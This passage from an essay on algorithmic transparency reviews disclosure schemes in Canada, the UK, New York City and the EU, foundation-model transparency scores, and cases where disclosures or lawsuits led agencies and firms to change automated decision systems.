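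Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". That is a fair description of what a person affected by a decision can do with an entry, but the register is more useful than that to journalists and researchers, who previously had to guess which systems existed before they could request records about them. A three-sentence entry about SSAName3 is enough for someone to ask the border agency for the system's error rates.

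The United Kingdom asks its public bodies for more detail. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has fields for human review, staff training and how people can appeal, all subjects that Das and colleagues found missing in Canada. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024 but had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

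New York City has had a similar difficulty with its own software. City & State (2026) reported on a State Comptroller review that found the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. Without an independent count, nobody can tell how many tools are still missing from the report.

### What AI developers disclose when they can choose

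The companies that build general-purpose models mostly decide for themselves what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them out of 100 on whether they disclose facts such as where their training data came from and how much computing power they used. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall does not measure exactly how much less the companies disclosed.

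The range of scores is more informative than the average, because one company could answer nearly every question even though all of them build large neural networks that nobody can fully explain. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. A company knows how much computing power it bought, so if it does not publish the figure, it is choosing to keep it secret.

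### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will eventually require more than any of these schemes, but the EU has postponed its main duties for decision systems, the high-risk rules, to December 2027. These include duties to prepare technical documentation, build systems that log events automatically, and keep the logs. Until then, the lender can run its network without the documents listed in Annex IV, unless other law requires them.

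The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lender that built its system on a language model could therefore obtain some information about that model before anyone had to document the lending system itself.

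In the United States, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should measure the companies against. Auditors whom a company selects and pays may also hesitate to criticise it.

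### Why the laws produce so little

A disclosure law may fail to produce useful information because it covers too little, firms decide for themselves whether it covers them, nobody enforces it, the records do not exist, or the systems are too complex to describe. The importance of each reason differs from one law to another.

Employers' discretion over whether they needed an audit probably did the most damage in New York, because it also weakened enforcement. When an employer's website has no audit, an inspector cannot establish a violation without learning how the employer uses its software. The city could change this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it does not need one. Inspectors could prove that a statement was false much more easily than they could prove that a missing audit broke the law, because they could compare the statement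 with the employer's software contract and with what its recruiters say they do.

*Weak enforcement* is a close second. Even when an employer had posted an audit, so discretion was not an issue, the Department missed most of the potential problems. Nobody knows how many of the 373 employers without a visible audit fall into each category. The city could estimate this by investigating what software a random sample of 100 of them use and how they use it.

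Missing records were the biggest problem for the requests to state and local governments. Stricter enforcement of records laws would not have helped much, because a judge cannot order an agency to hand over a validation report that nobody wrote. Agencies have to create these records when they buy or build the program.

Narrow scope limits every scheme, but in different ways. Records laws do not reach beyond the agency, New York's audits leave out age and disability, and Canada's register does not record how officers use a risk flag. These limits explain why a person may learn little even when everyone obeys the law, but not why so few employers posted audits or why a quarter of the Canadian entries did not specify their data.

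*Technical opacity* contributed very little. An employer can calculate an impact ratio for any software by counting, and a department can name its data sources without understanding its model. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) reached a similar conclusion about government programs, blaming secrecy on privatisation and automation rather than on the sophistication of the methods. She noted, however, that governments were not yet using machine learning widely. The disclosure laws mainly require facts that organisations can provide without explaining a model, so their record cannot show what would happen under a law that required the true reasons for each decision. A lender using a neural network would have the most trouble meeting that requirement.

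### Disclosures that led to changes

Lawsuits have the clearest record of success. Bloch-Wehba describes cases about Medicaid benefits, teaching jobs and criminal justice in which people obtained key information about the programs governments used. Courts repeatedly ruled that the government must use standards that people can find out and challenge. One of these cases, brought by Houston teachers, led the school district to change its dismissal policy. But suing takes money and patience, and Bloch-Wehba points out that the people affected are often poor. She favours records laws partly because a newspaper can use them on behalf of people who cannot afford to sue.

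Research also led to the correction of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, but the researchers did not rely on a disclosure law. They had unusually good data, and the manufacturer chose to cooperate.

A firm may also withdraw a system before outsiders know about it. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon developed software to screen CVs, found in tests that it disadvantaged women, and abandoned it. The public learned of this from a news report in 2018. A duty to test can therefore do some good even if nobody outside the firm reads the results, provided the firm is willing to act on them.

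Local Law 144 has led to at least one correction, though in the city's practices rather than an employer's. The Department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's report. It promised to send complaints to the right office, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software.
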